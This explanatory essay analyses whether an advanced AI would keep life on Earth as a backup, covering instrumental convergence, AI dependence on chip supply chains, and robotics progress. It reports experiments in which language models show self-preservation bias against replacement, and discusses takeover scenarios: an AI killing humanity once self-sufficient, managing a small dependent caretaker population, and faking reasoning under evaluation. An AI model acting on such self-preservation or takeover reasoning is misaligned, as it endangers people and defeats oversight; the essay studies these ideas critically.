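# Would an advanced AI have reason to preserve life on Earth as a backup against natural disasters?

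## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some people expect an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to protect life on Earth out of self-interest. An AI runs on machines that need electricity, cooling, networks and factories. A violent solar storm, an asteroid or a burst of gamma rays from a collapsing star could wreck all of these at once. Life has survived great disasters before, and people who survived this one could repair the machines or build new ones. If people died out, evolution might in time produce other creatures intelligent enough to invent computers. An AI with a reason to stay in existence would therefore have a reason to keep people, and perhaps the whole biosphere (all living things and the systems that sustain them), as a backup. *Goal retention AGI or ASI*, an essay on the discussion forum of the AI company Hugging Face, presents it as a matter of logic that a superintelligence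 (an AI far more capable than any person) would protect life as "insurance for its own existence".

Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The AI has goals that its continued operation serves.
2. Its operation depends on infrastructure: the power, cooling, networks, factories, mines and maintenance that keep computers running and replace them when they wear out.
3. A natural hazard could destroy that infrastructure.
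4. Life would survive the hazard.
5. The surviving life would restore the AI.
6. No cheaper backup would do as well.
7. Keeping life costs and endangers the AI less than the AI gains from it.

If all seven premises hold, the AI has good reason to keep life going. Each later step tests one or two of them, but the premises are not independent. A hazard helps the argument only if it is severe enough that the AI cannot recover unaided and mild enough that the rescuers survive. Evidence that a disaster would be more severe can therefore support the premise about machines and undermine the premise about life.

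The Hugging Face essay covers only part of the list. It argues at length that life survives catastrophes and that intelligent species develop technology quickly, but it discusses ordinary backups only briefly and never considers the resources needed to preserve life. It mentions gains from using up the biosphere only as examples of short-sighted reasoning. Such gaps are common. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast into chains of premises, and found that 76% of 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements.

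### Instrumental reasons and final goals

A driver carries a spare tyre in case she has a puncture on the way to see her sister. Seeing her sister is a final goal, something she values for its own sake. Her reason for carrying the tyre is an instrumental reason, which holds only because the tyre serves another goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses this passing of reasons from ends to means as "instrumental transmission". If she sells the car and takes the train, or finds a breakdown service that costs less than the tyre, she no longer has this reason to carry it, even though she wants to see her sister as much as before.

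The backup argument treats life on Earth like a spare tyre, something the AI keeps in case it needs it. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not require the AI to be kind or its designers to have succeeded in giving it human values. However, the protection lasts only as long as the AI needs a backup.

### Self-preservation as a means to other ends

The first premise goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless something counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that chooses whichever action leads to the most chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it ranks outcomes in which someone turns it off near the bottom and acts to prevent them, without any fear of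 death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) adds that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the reasoning, though very smart people continued to dispute it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the version of the idea that philosophers now debate. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one of these means. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often make success more likely if it is still around to act, which gives it a reason now to survive. Bostrom qualifies this claim, saying that the reason arises "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and that the agent cares about its survival "to some degree".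 Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", because an agent can have a strong instrumental reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as people do when they file their tax returns.

Two details in Bostrom's account matter for the backup argument. The first concerns what has to survive. Software can copy itself and move between machines, so an AI need not value any particular copy or computer. Bostrom treats keeping the same final goals as more fundamental than survival, and suggests that for such agents continuity of goals may be a key part of what survival means. An AI of this kind would want its backup to bring back something that pursued its goals. Descendants who built some unrelated AI would be no use to it. (For today's language models even the word "self" is unsettled. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a literature in which the model computes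 many characters and the helpful assistant is just one of them.)

Bostrom's list of useful means also includes acquiring resources, and he gives building backup systems and defences as one use for them. Living things occupy land and use matter and energy. The reasoning that gives an AI a motive to survive also gives it a motive to take these resources.

### The philosophical criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom conflates what would be useful to have with what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow won't pursue it because the time it would take matters more.

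To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. A function D assigns each possible world W a number, which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. If act A leads to world W with probability P_A(W), the expected utility of A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds. Gallow then draws D at random, assuming that each world's score has the same expected value, is distributed symmetrically around that value, and is independent of the other worlds' scores. Under those assumptions, given any two acts, such as staying on and switching off, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever their consequences.

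Sia's choices do lean in certain directions when she has more options or a series of decisions to make. In Gallow's models, she tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, she often does better by keeping her present desires, and she leans towards acts that open up further choices. Gallow shows that this last tendency is not the same as self-preservation. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette, because more of her possible plans include it.

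How much this damages the first premise depends on whether random desires are a fair model of an AI's goals, and they are a poor model of anything a company would train. Gallow mentions the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task, calls it fair, and sets it aside. An AI built to calculate digits of pi indefinitely will usually get more digits in the worlds where it keeps running, so its scores for those worlds are not independent draws. The result still shows that a wish to survive does not follow from intelligence and rationality alone. Anyone who defends the backup argument therefore has to add that the AI's goals reach far into the future and that its own survival would advance them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which gives her no reason to keep a backup against asteroids.

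Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, criticise the claim, which Gallow partly accepts, that a rational agent will keep its goals. Their criticism concerns goal preservation, not survival itself. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still has the goal. By the second day she has lost it, so leaving the wall half-painted doesn't conflict with any goal she holds. According to the paper, she is never instrumentally irrational.

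A critic on the forum LessWrong, who adapted the example from the paper, places the mistake at the moment Marian decides against the button, when she still wants a blue wall and knows that keeping the goal is a necessary means to it. According to the paper, however, instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will have dropped by the time it fails. Another commenter puts the disagreement in symbols, where V₀ is the agent's present values, Vₜ is its values at a later time t, and sₜ is the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present values and will guard them. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would, if it could, rewrite its values to be very easy to satisfy.

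The critic seems right about an agent that judges the future by its present values, which is the sort of agent Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually useful and claims only that dropping it is not irrational. That claim still bears on the backup argument, because an AI that could drop its goals without any error of reasoning could also, without error, stop caring whether the survivors of a disaster rebuilt an AI with those goals.

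### What current models do

Experiments on existing models give the first premise some support, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. In 2025 one group reported AI agents that resisted shutdown, and critics answered that conflicting instructions might explain it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for inconsistent advice instead. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a model must advise whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model faced each scenario twice, once told that it was the deployed system and once that it was the candidate. A model that based its advice on the scores should give the same answer both times. The team counted how often a model advised keeping the deployed system when told it was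 that system, but replacing it when told it was the candidate. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios, and rates across all 23 ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The main doubt about this result is that the prompt assigns the model a role, so a model told it is the deployed system may argue for keeping that system because the role calls for it, with nothing of its own at stake. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, attributes reported self-preservation to imitation of human behaviour in the training text, and argues that current language models have no final goals of their own, only the passing goals of their users. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues the opposite, that the tendency is genuine and measurable, although present models plan too poorly to act on it in any meaningful way. Uuk, Koivula and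 colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability.

Even on the most generous reading, these results are only about what a model advises when it might be replaced by a slightly better one. The backup argument depends on an AI that plans for rare disasters, possibly centuries away, and none of these experiments tests anything close to that.

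### Having a reason, recognising it and acting on it

An AI might have a reason to keep life and still not keep it, because it might not recognise the reason or other reasons might outweigh it.

It may take very little for an AI to have some reason to preserve life on Earth. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another critique of Bostrom, argues that arguments of this type need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and finds fault with the existing accounts. If anything that raises the chance of success counts, then an AI would have a reason to keep a rainforest that improved the odds of the AI's return by one in a billion. It would also have a reason to keep a great many other things. Gallow observes that birthday candles are instrumentally valuable if having them has no drawbacks, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will carry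 them around.

Whether an AI would recognise a reason to preserve life is a separate question, because an agent can reason coherently from a false belief. An AI that wrongly believed its bunkers could withstand any solar storm would see no need for human repairers, even if its logic were sound. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely, other things equal, to recognise their true instrumental reasons. This helps the backup argument only if the reason exists, since a more intelligent AI would also be quicker to notice a backup that needs fewer resources. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence may pursue familiar instrumental aims in ways nobody has thought of, so its aims are predictable but its particular actions are not. This is a difficulty for the backup argument, which predicts a particular action. The Hugging Face essay avoids the difficulty by definition, holding that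 an AI that fails to value life in this way "is not yet truly ASI". No AI could count as a counterexample under that definition, so it would not reassure people who had to live alongside an AI that disagreed.

Whether the AI's reason to preserve life would outweigh its other reasons depends on what else it could do with the same land, energy and attention, and on how much danger people pose to it. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. When it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour changes immediately, though its goal stays the same.

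## Decide which version of the argument is being judged

The "backup argument" can mean three different claims. In the repair version, an AI keeps people alive so that they can fix its machines after a disaster. In the rebuilding version, it preserves human civilisation so that people can build AI again if a disaster destroys every machine. In the evolution version, it preserves the biosphere so that another intelligent species can evolve and build AI if people die out too.

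Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, or none at all. Engineers restart power grids after storms, which shows that people can do the work the repair version requires, but an AI that wanted only engineers would have no reason to preserve a rainforest. The survival of mammals after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago is evidence for the evolution version, but it is little help in judging whether a human civilisation would have survived.

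Writers who defend the argument rarely distinguish between the claims. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics*, the sequel to the Hugging Face essay *Goal retention AGI or ASI*, describes a superintelligence that keeps people satisfied so that they will want to "repair or recreate it". Technicians with spare parts might repair an AI in a month, but recreating one would require mines, chemical plants, chip factories and people who know how to run them.

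### Where the argument comes from

The idea is older than the Hugging Face posts. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, expected AI to bring about a "Singularity", a change so rapid and deep that nobody can foresee what follows. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity. He expected them to be wise enough to keep people as "a fallback and backup", because human minds can work without a vast network. When asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, "About four hours." These remarks appear in Stewart Brand's summary of the talk, *Non-Singularity scenarios*, but not in Vinge's slides, so they were probably asides.

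Five years later Kaj Sotala, who was drafting a survey of proposals for dealing with AI risk, asked LessWrong readers for help with a nearly empty category called "They Will Need Us". It covered claims that AI would always need something people have and would therefore preserve them. One of Sotala's two sources was Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The other was an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, but a respondent pointed out that it concerns whether human minds could be machines and gives machines no reason to preserve people.

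Sotala wanted reasons to think that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something it could not replace, not arguments from trade. Respondents offered few. One, who had interviewed Vinge for a book, recalled a plain statement of the rebuilding version: if all the machines went away, people would work their way up to a Singularity again, because it is in their nature. Another observed that people had already started the system once, which made them a better-tested backup than most. Someone else asked whether an AI that needed people might kill them anyway.

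The finished survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), sorts the arguments for doing nothing about AI risk under three headings: AI is too distant to matter, the risk is small, or human extinction would be acceptable. "They will need us" isn't one of them. The closest argument, in the survey's discussion of how AI might fit into society, is the trade argument that Sotala had set aside: even an AI better than people at everything would gain more from trading with them than from harming them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply with the history of British horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Owners would still have employed the other horses at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed.

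This reply weakens the backup argument less than the trade argument. A trading partner has to be useful enough each year to justify keeping it, whereas a backup can sit unused for a century and still prove worth keeping when the main system fails. A farmer with a tractor might sensibly keep one horse for breakdowns, though not if a second tractor would be cheaper and just as reliable.

Even writers who collect reasons for sparing humanity tend to miss the backup argument. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) presents around 40 arguments to a future AI and lists practical uses for people, from sorting garbage to serving as something to trade with alien AIs, but the list doesn't include restoring the AI after a disaster. This omission doesn't show that the backup argument is wrong, but the case for it is mostly in forum posts and passing remarks, and a reader who wants to judge it has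 to supply many of the missing steps.

### The repair version

In 2025 A. Nobody posted *Living with AGI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A. Nobody expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work, to wipe humanity out, and presents caretaking as the only realistic way some people might survive alongside an AI devoted to a single task.

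The case begins with a severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can burn out electronics), a worldwide malfunction or a similar event that disables digital and robotic systems everywhere. The AI's shielding, spare systems and self-repairing robots all fail. People have no circuits to burn out, so they can still go into the damaged power stations and improvise. A. Nobody adds that people handle unforeseen situations well, recover from injuries and learn from experience without reprogramming.

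An AI could have two reasons for keeping people here. The much stronger one is that people and machines break down from different causes. When one event disables a system and its backups together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A thousand spare robots give little protection against an event that destroys the kind of chip they all contain. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* similarly treats semiconductors as a possible single point of failure for civilisation, because near-identical parts are in everything. Even a slow and clumsy human repairer would be valuable if every robot had failed, and A. Nobody accordingly describes people as a "redundancy system", kept in addition to the AI's own arrangements. The weaker reason is that people are more skilful repairers than machines. Better robots would remove that advantage, and A. Nobody concedes in the same essay that "AGI doesn't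 truly need humans" and could almost certainly design systems to do all of this work, in many cases better.

Very few people would benefit. Every extra person uses food, space and medical care that the AI could spend on something else, and a large population is harder to watch. In A. Nobody's view, an AI would therefore keep the smallest group that could do the job and control whether its members have children. It would also keep them comfortable, because people who had never known life without the AI, and who depended on it for everything, would repair it out of fear of losing what it gave them. According to A. Nobody, this would work better than breeding or engineering people to obey, which might destroy the inventiveness that made them worth keeping.

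This plan is weak because the AI would have the least influence over its caretakers when it most needed their help. It keeps them in case a disaster cuts them off from it, but A. Nobody acknowledges that some of them might then start to think for themselves and notice that the AI was not all-powerful. A. Nobody also would not bet on an AI choosing to keep people at all, and accepts that a ruthless optimiser might find even a tiny risk of rebellion intolerable.

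### The rebuilding version

In this version, the machines are destroyed beyond repair, and the AI needs a society that can make new ones. *Goal retention AGI or ASI* calls intelligent civilisations "the fastest way to rebuild superintelligence", far faster than waiting for evolution to start over from single-celled life. It says these civilisations should be tough enough to survive the catastrophe and willing to rebuild afterwards.

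The two versions have the AI treat people in nearly opposite ways. In A. Nobody's version, it keeps a small, dependent group near the machines and manages them closely. The AI in *Goal retention AGI or ASI* avoids managing people because it expects control to weaken them, and it lets their intelligence develop by itself. This second approach seems right for rebuilding. A few hundred caretakers who had never made a decision without the AI could perhaps replace a transformer, but they could not recreate an electronics industry. An AI that followed A. Nobody's advice would therefore give up its backup against the loss of every machine. An AI that left billions of people free would accept the risk of rebellion that A. Nobody wanted to remove.

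One argument for the rebuilding version is that people have built computers once, starting with stone tools and no idea that a computer was possible. Survivors of a disaster would start with libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that it could be done. But this argument rests on a single case. Vinge, who found the backup idea plausible, asks in the slides for the 2007 talk how fast humanity could recover from a major catastrophe and whether full recovery is possible. Vinge admits that "we know almost nothing" about repeated cycles of collapse and recovery, and recommends self-sufficient settlements in space partly so that humanity would have more than one history to learn from.

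The long record of life surviving catastrophes is evidence about species and ecosystems. No industrial economy existed during the asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions in that record, so we can't use it to judge whether one would recover.

It also matters which AI the survivors would build. If they repair the old one, its software and goals may still be on its disks. If it is completely lost, they would have to write or train a new one, presumably for their own purposes. *Goal retention AGI or ASI* treats the re-emergence of superintelligence as the AI's own survival. That makes sense for an AI that only wants superintelligence to exist, but not for one that needs its own goals carried on.

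### The evolution version

The two Hugging Face posts focus mostly on this version. They point out that life has survived asteroid impacts, ice ages, droughts and supervolcanoes over billions of years, and that several species have developed tool use, problem-solving and self-awareness. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics* gives four reasons why life makes a good backup: it can produce new intelligent beings after a catastrophe, it adapts without anyone directing it, it works on different principles from machines, and it has a long record of resilience. *Goal retention AGI or ASI* adds that DNA samples would not be enough, because animals also pass learned behaviour to their offspring, and that behaviour is lost when the last members of a species die.

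Technological backups, by contrast, are said to be useful in the short term "but not over geological timescales". This is probably the most persuasive point in either post. Living things have copied and repaired themselves for billions of years without outside maintenance, whereas a buried computer decays unless something maintains it. An AI with goals tens of millions of years ahead would have few other backups that could last as long.

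The evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. *Goal retention AGI or ASI* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical study that pools earlier results) in which Hong and colleagues combined 46 experiments that varied both the number of species and the environment. They found that diversity helped ecosystems function as conditions changed. This gives some support to the premise that a varied biosphere would survive a disaster. But it has no bearing on whether a surviving ecosystem would produce a species that built computers, since an ecosystem can function for a very long time without producing one.

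The posts argue that intelligence has emerged many times and that advanced technology follows it almost at once by the standards of planetary history. But the intelligence that has emerged many times is the kind that lets an animal use a tool or solve a puzzle. Only one species on Earth has built a computer, so the claim that technology follows quickly rests on a single example. Even if it does, "quickly" on a planetary timescale could mean millions of years.

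*Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics* also weakens its own argument by proposing that an AI would do better to move most of its operations into space, where low gravity puts less strain on equipment, nothing rusts, and asteroids and sunlight supply materials and power. The paper presents this as good for life on Earth, since the AI would no longer compete with it for resources. However, an AI with its main systems in space would survive an asteroid strike on Earth without help. It would need life as a backup only against events that destroyed its machines in space but spared life on Earth.

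### Whether an AI that disagrees must be reasoning badly

*Goal retention AGI or ASI* attributes an AI's disagreement with the paper's conclusion to "a fundamental flaw" in the AI's reasoning. It also lists questions for telling a true superintelligence from an unfinished one. The first is whether the AI recognises that it needs biodiversity and intelligent life for its own long-term survival.

No AI can be a counterexample under such a test. If a very capable AI cleared the Amazon for solar panels, anyone applying the test would conclude that it was not truly superintelligent.

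An AI could also disagree with the argument without reasoning badly. Gallow's Sia is one example, in the case where all she wants is to deliver a quart of milk. Another AI might examine the historical record of sabotage and conclude that people were more likely to wreck its machines than to repair them. It might be wrong, but the error would be factual, and people could argue with it about the evidence.

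The essay tries to rule out such cases by naming three things that seem important for "any intelligent being": preserving itself, doing things that make sense, and dealing with uncertainty. The argument depends mainly on the first, which the essay assumes. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, point out that people often understand one another's values and still disagree. An AI could likewise understand every step of the backup argument and have no reason to act on it, because nothing it wanted required it to exist in a million years.

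The appeal to uncertainty is stronger. Nobody can predict the distant future, so a careful planner should keep several different kinds of backup. This does not settle whether people or wild animals should be among them, because it is also uncertain whether they would help.

Evidence could refute the thesis only if it were stated with a measure of good reasoning that doesn't mention life. Researchers might, for example, score AI systems on how well they predict equipment failures and plan recoveries, then check whether the systems with better scores more often choose to protect living things, even when this sets back their other aims. If they didn't, that would be evidence against the thesis. The study would have to account for the possibility, raised in the essay, that an advanced AI could fake the expected reasoning when it knew people were evaluating it. The essay makes faking easier by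 publishing the expected answers in advance.

### Other reasons to keep life

Some arguments that sound like the backup argument are about something else. *L'IA dépendante de l'humanité pour sa survie ?* ("Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?"), published on the French website Techno-Science (Adrien, 2026), starts from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a roughly 10% risk of human extinction and asks whether an intelligence superior to ours could survive without us. Adrien argues that AI's natural environment is the industrial and computing infrastructure people have built, rather than the Earth itself, because nature supplies neither processors nor stable electricity. On this view, an AI on Earth depends on power stations, cooling systems, maintenance and component factories much as an astronaut in space depends on equipment for oxygen, water and a bearable temperature.

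The astronaut comparison is a good illustration of continuous dependence, because an astronaut needs oxygen every minute, whether or not anything goes wrong. An AI in that position has a strong reason not to kill the people who run its power stations, and the reason lasts until the AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning it can run, repair and replace all its infrastructure without human labour. Adrien allows that robots could gradually let AI systems act on their own in the physical world. The backup argument makes the bolder claim that an AI would have a reason to keep people even once it no longer needed them for day-to-day operation. Evidence that today's data centres depend on human workers cannot establish that claim.

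Machines might also need living things to keep the planet cool. Plants and plankton take carbon dioxide out of the air, which affects how warm the Earth gets, and computers work badly in the heat. If an AI had no easier way to regulate the climate, it would have a reason to preserve a working biosphere, which includes far more life than A. Nobody's small band of caretakers. But the AI would be using the biosphere for everyday cooling rather than as a backup, so it would want the biosphere even if no disaster ever happened, and would stop wanting it after moving somewhere cold.

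An AI might also spare people because extinction is irreversible and it could later regret causing it, or because it expected alien civilisations to judge it by how it had treated its makers. Neither reason involves restoring the AI after a failure.

### How to place a new text

Four questions are usually enough to tell which version a writer has in mind. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

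| | Repair version | Rebuilding version | Evolution version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom or what does the AI keep? | A group of people with technical skills | A civilisation that could develop an electronics industry | A biosphere |
| What must they do? | Fix damaged machines | Build AI again from nothing | Evolve intelligence, then build AI |
| After which event? | One that disables machines but leaves much of the hardware and stored software intact | One that destroys every machine and leaves people alive | One that destroys every machine and kills all the people |
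| How soon? | Within weeks or years | Over generations, perhaps many | Over millions of years |

The question about the event is the best one to start with. If a writer names no event, the argument is probably about trade, or about daily dependence, as in Adrien's astronaut comparison. A writer who names a solar storm and then praises the resilience of life over billions of years has switched to a different version of the argument, because a storm that left people unharmed would leave nothing for evolution to replace.

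Some texts cannot be assigned to one version of the argument. In Brand's summary, Vinge's AIs keep people as a fallback because human minds can function without massive connectivity, which suggests that people would repair a network failure. In the interview that the LessWrong respondent recalled, all the machines disappear and people start again, which is the rebuilding version, and Vinge may have believed both.

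## Establish what the AI still needs people for

In response to fears of a rogue AI, Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that today's AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance, "all from humans, pretty much around the clock". This is hard to dispute as a description of 2026, but the backup argument depends on how long it will stay true.

### What keeps an AI running

An AI model runs in a data centre, a building full of computers with its own cooling and emergency power. If the electricity fails and the emergency supply runs out, the model stops at once. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling fails. Pumps, fans and cables wear out more slowly, and a well-stocked site might manage for weeks or months without a delivery if somebody is there to fit the parts. Most of the electricity comes from a public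 grid. People run the grid's power plants, and its many parts can break and need replacing, as the research group AI Impacts points out in an essay on whether an AI could kill everyone without endangering itself.

The chips last for years, but they are the hardest part to replace. An AI accelerator, a chip that does the many simultaneous calculations an AI model requires, begins as quartz in a mine. A smelter heats the quartz with carbon to release the silicon, and a chemical plant purifies it. Another factory melts the silicon, grows it into a single large crystal and slices that into thin discs called wafers. A fabrication plant, or fab, then spends months building circuits on each wafer in layers, using light to print the patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Other plants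 cut up the wafer, connect each chip to its memory and test it. A technician then installs it in a server, perhaps on another continent.

According to AI Impacts, each step in this chain has "only a few key players", and much of what they know is unwritten. Engineers learn it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discuss this problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

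A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator, lasts about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. An AI running a million GPUs would have to replace 143,000 to 200,000 a year, or roughly 400 to 550 a day. If deliveries stopped and the chips had an even mix of ages, half would reach the end of that lifespan within two and a half to three and a half years. The AI could make its supply last longer by switching some chips off and saving them. The physical limit may also be longer than seven years, because owners retire some working chips when newer ones can do more computing with the same electricity.

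No one knows how many people all this takes. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present population of AI systems takes tens of millions, and Lee doesn't disagree. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AI. The total is large partly because the work is spread across many places. Lee points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. A. Nobody's small group of caretakers could not keep today's AI running for long.

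### Three stages of dependence

AI is now at the first stage, in which it depends on human labour. If everyone died tonight, the power stations would soon shut down and AI would stop running.

At the second stage, machines can maintain existing infrastructure. Robots refuel the power stations, mend the cables and replace the pumps, but people still make the chips. If everyone died, the AI would keep working until its hardware wore out, which would take five to seven years on the figures above, or longer with careful rationing.

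The third stage is self-sufficiency, which Cotra (2026) proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* as a clearer milestone than AGI, a label people argue about without reaching agreement. She defines it as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. If a plague killed everyone, these systems would maintain their power plants, mine more quartz and make more chips.

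At the first stage, an AI already depends on people to keep running, so they are more than a backup. Like Adrien's astronaut, it would certainly fail without its support system, whereas an AI without a backup only runs a risk.

The backup argument begins when that daily dependence ends, which can happen for one job before another. At the second stage, an AI whose robots normally repaired the grid might keep human electricians in case something disabled the robots, as in the repair version. But it would keep the people in the chip fabs because nothing else could make its chips. Only a self-sufficient AI would keep people purely as a backup.

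Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway point, at which the AI has all the expertise and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it tells them to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he expects it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. These people would make a poor backup, because a disaster that stopped the AI would also cut off their instructions, and workers who had only ever followed instructions might not know how to restart a power station. An AI could therefore still depend on people's daily work when they were no longer able to rescue it.

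### An AI that killed everyone too soon

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts replies in its essay that if this happened to a society like ours, the AI would probably die too, because no one would be left to run the grid or make chips.

The essay accepts that a very intelligent AI might work out how to do these jobs itself, but says that it couldn't be confident without trying, and would otherwise be staking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force people with the right skills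 to work for it. That would mean controlling a great many people in many countries, which is harder than winning over a small group.

One reader commented under the essay that an AI seeking power would obviously need people for "more than zero days", and that the interesting question was how many more. The reader also objected that the essay leaves out partial solutions because it doesn't approach the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. This objection seems right. The essay gives an AI a reason to spare people only until it has secured its supply chain.

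The wait may also attract less attention than the essay suggests. The essay assumes that an AI practising chip manufacture would alarm people, but companies have their own reasons to automate the work. Cotra expects them to train AI on fab workers' unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, especially while TSMC cannot meet demand for chips. In that case the AI would not have to practise in secret, because its owners would arrange and pay for the practice.

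In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests that AI may destroy most alien civilisations within 200 years, as a possible explanation for why we see no signs of them. Present AI may need a biological civilisation, Garrett writes, but "it's hard to imagine" that a superintelligence would. It might see living things as a nuisance because they use energy and take up space. Garrett also doubts that it would want to merge with living bodies, since they need complicated maintenance and decline quickly.

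Garrett doesn't explain how the superintelligence would take over the mines and factories, and another part of the paper suggests that this could be slow. There Garrett contrasts AI, which can improve almost without physical constraints, with space travel, which is limited by energy and materials. A self-sufficient AI would face the same kind of limits. Garrett may still be right about the eventual outcome, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't provide the robots needed to run the mines and factories.

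### What robots can do in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that takes in images and instructions and controls a robot's movements. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* ("Google launches its most powerful robot model") (宋, 2026) describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. The head of Apptronik, the robot's maker, said performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly on the real production line. The companies call the trial a proof of concept and have not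 published how many attempts it included or how fast the robot worked.

The trial shows that a robot can do a useful factory job with known parts in a prepared place. After a disaster, a repair robot would have to find out what was broken, reach it through debris and perhaps improvise a part that nobody had in stock. It might not have weeks to train for the job. Small error rates also add up over a long repair. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the robot can't correct its mistakes, it will finish the job only 44% of the time (0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report on the release, includes an online comment that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what matters. A robot that noticed its errors and tried again would finish the 20-step job much more often.

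Results on other tasks vary widely. In the same report, the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* has figures for the previous generation that are more relevant to repair. A humanoid with human-like hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Robot arms with simple grippers did better at fine work, with a success rate of 89.6% on precise insertion tasks. A robot mechanic might therefore not need human-like hands.

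Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The company reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

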